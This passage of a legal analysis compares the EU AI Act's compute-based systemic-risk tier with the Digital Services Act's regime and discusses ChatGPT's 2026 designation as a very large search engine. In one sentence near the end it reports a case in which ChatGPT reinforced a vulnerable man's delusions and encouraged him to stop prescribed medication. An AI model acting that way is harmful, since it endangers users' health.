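The DSA also relies much more on outsiders to check what companies do. Its auditors, vetted researchers and published risk assessments have no counterpart in Article 55. Kutterer noted in January 2024 that rules giving researchers access to advanced models were "noticeably lacking", and the final text did not add them. Instead, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against its risks, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal and recall are standard remedies in product-safety law, on which the AI Act as a whole is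 based. With less outside scrutiny, oversight of models depends heavily on the AI Office's staff and expertise, and the AI Act does not let it charge a supervisory fee to pay for them.

### A worked example

Developers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

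Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the threshold of 10^25, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities even if nobody has used it. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on the same data takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold, and the model would need about 208 trillion tokens to pass it. With 15 trillion tokens, a model passes the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

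The formula covers only the main training run. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, computation used before release for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) also counts. This additional computation could push a model over the threshold if it is already close, but is unlikely to multiply the small model's total by fourteen.

If a small model runs inside an online platform or search engine with 50 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission must designate the service under the DSA. Under the AI Act, the model remains outside the top tier unless the Commission decides otherwise. The presumption about reach in Annex XIII might not apply, because it is based on business users, not consumers, and a model offered only through its developer's own app may have no business users. The Commission could still take the 50 million users into account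 if they are registered, but it would have to explain how such a small model poses risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

### Compute or reach

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know early whether a model will pass it. Training a large model requires reserving computing capacity in advance, so a provider can tell before training ends. Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, gives this as the reason for early notification. Early warning is essential for some risks, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because a regulator that waited for the model to reach 45 million users would act far too late.

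Compute is harder for a regulator to measure than for a developer. In a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The DSA has a similar weakness, since platforms count their own users, but outsiders can see that a platform is popular.

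The more serious objection is that compute may be a poor measure of capability. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft, argue that it is getting worse as developers improve three techniques:

- distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one;
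- fine-tuning, which can add capabilities to an existing model cheaply;
- specialised smaller models, which can do well in their field with little compute.

Distillation is perhaps the most awkward case. Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so when a large model writes training examples for a small one, that compute should count toward the small model's total. But the recital does not mention the far larger amount of compute used to train the large model. A distilled model can therefore gain part of a frontier model's ability while staying well below the threshold.

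An official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute, and said that many models had probably passed the threshold. The threshold therefore misses some capable models and includes others that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would include fewer models that are behind the frontier but miss more of the capable ones. The official wanted to adjust the threshold and add capability benchmarks, which is more sensible than changing the number alone. Article 51 already allows the Commission to do both.

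Even a perfect measure of capability would miss some of the risks that concerned the drafters of the DSA, because a chatbot can pose them without running on a frontier model. Röttger and colleagues focus on biases, by which they mean tendencies to select or frame information in a certain way. Their example is a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. This hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions. A chatbot could similarly reinforce gender stereotypes, spread the norms of one culture or mislead people about climate change.

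The study contrasts risks from reach with those of frontier capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Capability risks could be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely they are, and they mostly involve deliberate misuse. Risks from reach are probably less severe, but they come from ordinary use and are "almost certainly materialising right now". The study gives examples of such harm rather than measurements, so "almost certainly" is rather strong. The distinction is still convincing, and it means that compute and reach measure different risks, so a regulator worried about both kinds needs both measures.

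Röttger and colleagues also propose a way to count a model's users. Companies that serve many users through an app, a website or an API would report each month, for each model they offer, how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. Companies with few users would be exempt. The AI Office would then add up the figures for each model. This partly answers Google's objection, because the count would come from the companies that deal with users directly and not only from the developer. People who only read a model's output would not count, whereas under the DSA seeing content is enough. Röttger and colleagues argue that counting these readers would put almost every internet user within reach of the major models.

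The proposal has gaps. It would count a person three times if they used the same model through three apps. The study predicts that this would make little difference overall but does not test it. It also leaves open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. The study suggests that reach should matter only above "millions of users" but gives no exact threshold, because there are no reliable public user figures for individual models in the EU. It acknowledges that a test based on reach would cover more companies and could distract regulators from the most dangerous models.

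### The threshold and the list by December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and pressure to do so has been growing. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025.

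In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If these are the criteria in Annex XIII, a numerical threshold for end users is unlikely to come soon. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April tens of models were likely to pass the compute threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 51 unchanged, and no delegated act appears to have changed the threshold since.

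The Commission does not appear to have published the list of models that Article 52 requires, or to have designated any model by decision. Models above the threshold do not need to be designated, so the systemic-risk tier may still contain models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that when the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. The Office must therefore have a working idea of which models are in the tier, but the public has no official way to check.

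## How the two laws have been applied to AI since 2025

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers in the top tier to assess systemic risks but, unlike Article 34 of the DSA, does not list them. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides a list. Independent experts drafted it after several rounds of comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but signatories such as OpenAI can use the Code to show that they comply with the law.

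### Which risks a provider must assess

The Code's safety and security chapter specifies four risks that a signatory must assess for every model in the tier. These risks overlap only partly with the DSA's list.

| Risk specified in the Code | What it covers | Nearest item in Article 34 DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | helping people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials | public security, public health |
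| Loss of control | people becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | none |
| Cyber offence | helping people to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks | public security |
| Harmful manipulation | distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | civic discourse and elections |

The Code's four risks do not cover discrimination, privacy, media pluralism, most of the other fundamental rights on the DSA's list, or gender-based violence, although one of the four, manipulation, can affect several of these. The DSA's drafters had in mind harms that people could already see on social networks and marketplaces, whereas the Code focuses on what the most capable models might soon make possible.

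This choice caused a political dispute while the Code was still in draft. The third draft, from March 2025, had the same four mandatory risks and moved others, including risks to fundamental rights, to a list that providers could choose to consider. Later that month, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. They objected that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and that a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. The Act's text supported their objection, since the definition in Article 3(65) mentions fundamental rights.

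The final Code partly met the lawmakers' demands. The four specified risks did not change, but a signatory must now also consider five broad types of risk, which match the interests that Article 3(65) protects, and identify any other risks its model could pose on a systemic scale. The examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes. Signatories must therefore look for these risks, but there is no guarantee that they will find any. Article 3(65) covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a provider could argue that gender bias is not such a risk because small models show it too. The Code could not remove that limit because it is in the law itself.

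A practical argument for the shorter list is that a developer can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack. The model's effect on an election is much harder to test because it depends on who uses the model, through which product and how often. The operator of a service can better study that effect, but only some of the products built on a model belong to services that the DSA covers.

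### Delegation and uncertainty

Critics of both laws say that "systemic risk" is so broad a term that whoever decides what it covers is making political choices. For example, a platform that decides how much lawful but misleading content to demote before an election is weighing free speech against the integrity of the vote. Under the DSA, the company makes that choice first and the Commission reviews it. Under the AI Act, experts drafted the Code and the Commission assessed whether it was adequate.

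Some critics connect this to the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use can be reviewed, but not wide discretion to make policy. In a 2014 case about the EU's financial markets regulator, the court accepted the delegation of considerable powers because the legislators had set precise conditions for using them.

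The best reply to the Meroni objection is that a company assessing its own risks does not exercise a delegated public power. It cannot bind anyone else, and the Commission can reject its assessment and fine it. Meroni also does not fit the Commission's own role, because the Commission is a treaty institution. The relevant limit on that role is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which reserves the "essential elements" of a law for the legislature. The legal objection therefore looks weak, at least in its Meroni form. The democratic objection is stronger, because Parliament never voted on moving fundamental rights from one list to another, although the move changed what the largest AI developers had to check.

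Another criticism applies only to the AI Act. A risk, in the usual sense, is a harm whose probability and severity can be at least roughly estimated. But a model enters the Act's top tier mainly because of its training compute, often before anyone knows what it can do. Critics argue that the term "systemic risk" is therefore misleading, because it implies that the danger has been measured when it is mostly unknown.

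This description is largely correct, but it is a weak argument against the rules. EU law allows precautionary measures when the science is unsettled, as long as the danger is not purely hypothetical. Most of the duties in Article 55, such as testing models and reporting incidents, are ways to reduce uncertainty. A rule that applied only after regulators had good estimates of the probabilities would come too late for the gravest harms. The criticism is still a reason not to read the tier as a list of dangerous models. The DSA partly shares this problem, since nobody can say with much confidence how far a recommender system has changed an election result.

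### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA became relevant to AI in a different way, through the number of people using one product. On 22 October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's search function had averaged 120.4 million monthly active users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The figure covered the six months to 30 September and was about 2.7 times the DSA threshold. Zalando had challenged its designation over how its users were counted, but the dispute over ChatGPT was about what kind of service it is, because Article 33 applies only to online platforms and search engines.

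Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service in which users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and which returns results "in any format". In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) apply this definition to ChatGPT with and without its search function. With search switched on, ChatGPT sends queries to outside search providers and writes an answer with links to live sites. Website owners can opt out, but the words "in principle" allow for that, and Google does not index every page either.

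If results can take "any format", it should not matter that a chatbot answers in prose instead of a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on recital 119 of the AI Act, according to which a chatbot may count as a search engine under the DSA if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single output. A recital in a later law cannot change the DSA's definition, but it is good evidence of how the legislators understood that definition.

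The word "intermediary" is harder to apply to ChatGPT. The DSA divides intermediaries into services that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information, but ChatGPT writes much of its own. Tobias Mast, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but notes that legislators designed the DSA for services that distribute third-party content, so some provisions fit chatbots imperfectly. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT hosts information because it stores users' prompts, and that users implicitly ask for this by using the service. That argument is a bit strained, and a simpler one is that ordinary search engines do not fit the three categories neatly either, yet the legislators plainly meant to cover them.

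Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) similarly argues for looking at what the service does. It adds the economic argument that chatbots send far fewer readers to publishers than traditional search does, which threatens media pluralism. This may be a good reason to want ChatGPT in the top tier, but it is irrelevant to designation, which under Article 33 depends only on the type of service and the number of users. The essay is therefore wrong to make designation depend on identifying systemic risks.

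ChatGPT without web access is much harder to classify as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that retrieving knowledge from a model's parameters resembles looking it up in an index, and that excluding such retrieval would put form over substance. But a model that answers from memory does not search any website, let alone all of them. Article 3(q), which defines the active users of a search engine, also refers to people who see "indexed" information. On this reading, a conversation without web access is not a search, even if the user is looking for facts.

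### From the count to the designation

The Commission took ten months to decide how to classify ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. MLex reported that in December 2025 a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether ChatGPT's search and conversation functions were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. Early in 2026 the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. It was still assessing the question in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*).

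On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and added Reddit and Roblox to the list of platforms. OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to be designated, and the only other designated search engines were Google Search and Bing. The European Commission's register lists 364 million monthly users for Google Search, 159.1 million for ChatGPT and 119 million for Bing.

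The Commission's public reasoning is very short. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission describing ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", and therefore as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. In Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), Virkkunen justified the three designations by the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". This is the DSA's original argument, based on a service's reach regardless of how capable the underlying model is.

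The Commission could also have called ChatGPT a platform, at least in part. Paying users can build and publish customised versions, called custom GPTs, for others to find, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this meets the definition of an online platform. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests a reason to avoid that label. Platforms have a "safe harbour" from liability for content that users upload, and applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is someone else's content. A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had published a user count for search, while nobody outside the company knew how many people used custom GPTs.

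### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's figure covers only people who use the search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every user, because search is available to all of them and ChatGPT triggers it automatically. They also state that ChatGPT runs a search for 46% of queries, but they cite a Forbes article on company culture, so the figure deserves little weight.

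The difference does not affect designation, because the number of search users alone is far above 45 million, but it does affect what OpenAI has to assess. Stan cites a Politico report that the designation leaves most conversations uncovered. In Stan's example, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion with ChatGPT about whom to vote for may not.

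Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision more broadly. They think it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating chat as a "related system", which Article 34 requires a provider to include in its risk assessment. They also mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not for its messaging. That precedent could help OpenAI, since it shows that a designation can name a whole app but be based on only one part of it.

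Some of the most serious harms linked to chatbots arise in long conversations that may involve no search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation into a case where ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. Article 34 covers serious harm to mental well-being, but an assessment confined to search would probably miss a case like this.

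The broader reading seems better. Snapchat users can tell a private message from a public post, but ChatGPT uses the same model and the same window whether or not it searches the web, and it can do both in a single conversation. Assessing how the search function affects users would be hard without examining the model that writes the answers. This argument is weaker for conversations that never involve a search. The Commission's decision may settle the question once it is public, but the register still marked the text as "not yet available" on 6 November 2026.

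Very large services must also offer at least one recommender system that does not rely on profiling, but Il Sole 24 Ore points out that it is unclear when a chatbot counts as having a recommender system. The duty to keep a public archive of advertisements is easier to apply. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Vetted researchers will be able to request internal data, for example to study which news sites ChatGPT cites and how this affects publishers.

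By early December 2026 none of these duties had yet taken effect, and no court challenge by OpenAI appears to have become public. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives an average of 185.6 million monthly search users for the six months to 30 September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier. Enforcement, if it comes, is likely to be slow. The Commission designated the marketplace Temu in May 2024 and took two years to fine it €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products.

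### When one product falls under both laws

The DSA's top tier can also cover AI that is a feature of a service already in it. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the chatbot Grok and the recommender systems of X, a platform it had designated in 2023. X already had to assess the risks of its features, so the Commission did not have to decide whether Grok was a search engine.

In both situations, the provider of the underlying model may also have duties under the AI Act. According to Recital 118 of that law, an AI model or system embedded in a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. Regulators should therefore presume that the provider has met the AI Act's "corresponding obligations", unless the model turns out to pose significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover.

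If OpenAI assesses how ChatGPT's answers could mislead voters and takes measures under Article 35 of the DSA, it could argue that it need not repeat the work for the same risk under the AI Act. Loss of control is different because Article 34 of the DSA does not list it. Help with biological weapons might count as a threat to public security under the DSA, but a risk assessment for a search engine is an odd place to address it, especially since other companies can use the same model through an API without using ChatGPT.

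The exception is therefore likely to matter most for the risks that the Code of Practice makes mandatory. The presumption also covers only duties that have an equivalent in the DSA, and protecting a model's parameters from theft has no obvious one. A provider would be unwise to rely on the presumption alone, because it appears only in recital 118 and not in any article of the AI Act. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* similarly warns companies that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other.

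The overlap also raises the question of who supervises AI systems. The Commission enforces both the DSA's rules for very large platforms and search engines and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the 2024 AI Act left most AI systems to national authorities. The AI Office could supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and the model behind it. In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to make this power exclusive, except for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. It also asked for exclusive power over AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated very large platform or search engine.

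ChatGPT would meet both conditions in the proposal, because OpenAI develops both the model and the product, and the service is now designated. The second condition would matter more for a marketplace that builds its shopping assistant on another company's model, because national authorities would otherwise supervise the assistant under the AI Act while the Commission supervised the marketplace under the DSA. Parliament and the Council negotiated changes to the proposal before the Omnibus took effect in July 2026, so the exact division of powers now in force may differ from the one the Commission proposed.

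Putting one institution in charge of both laws would reduce the risk of contradictory orders, but the duties under each law would remain separate. OpenAI would still need a yearly DSA risk assessment and audit for ChatGPT, and separate evaluations under the AI Act for any model in the top tier. The change would also concentrate more power in the Commission, which is the concern behind the criticism of delegation.
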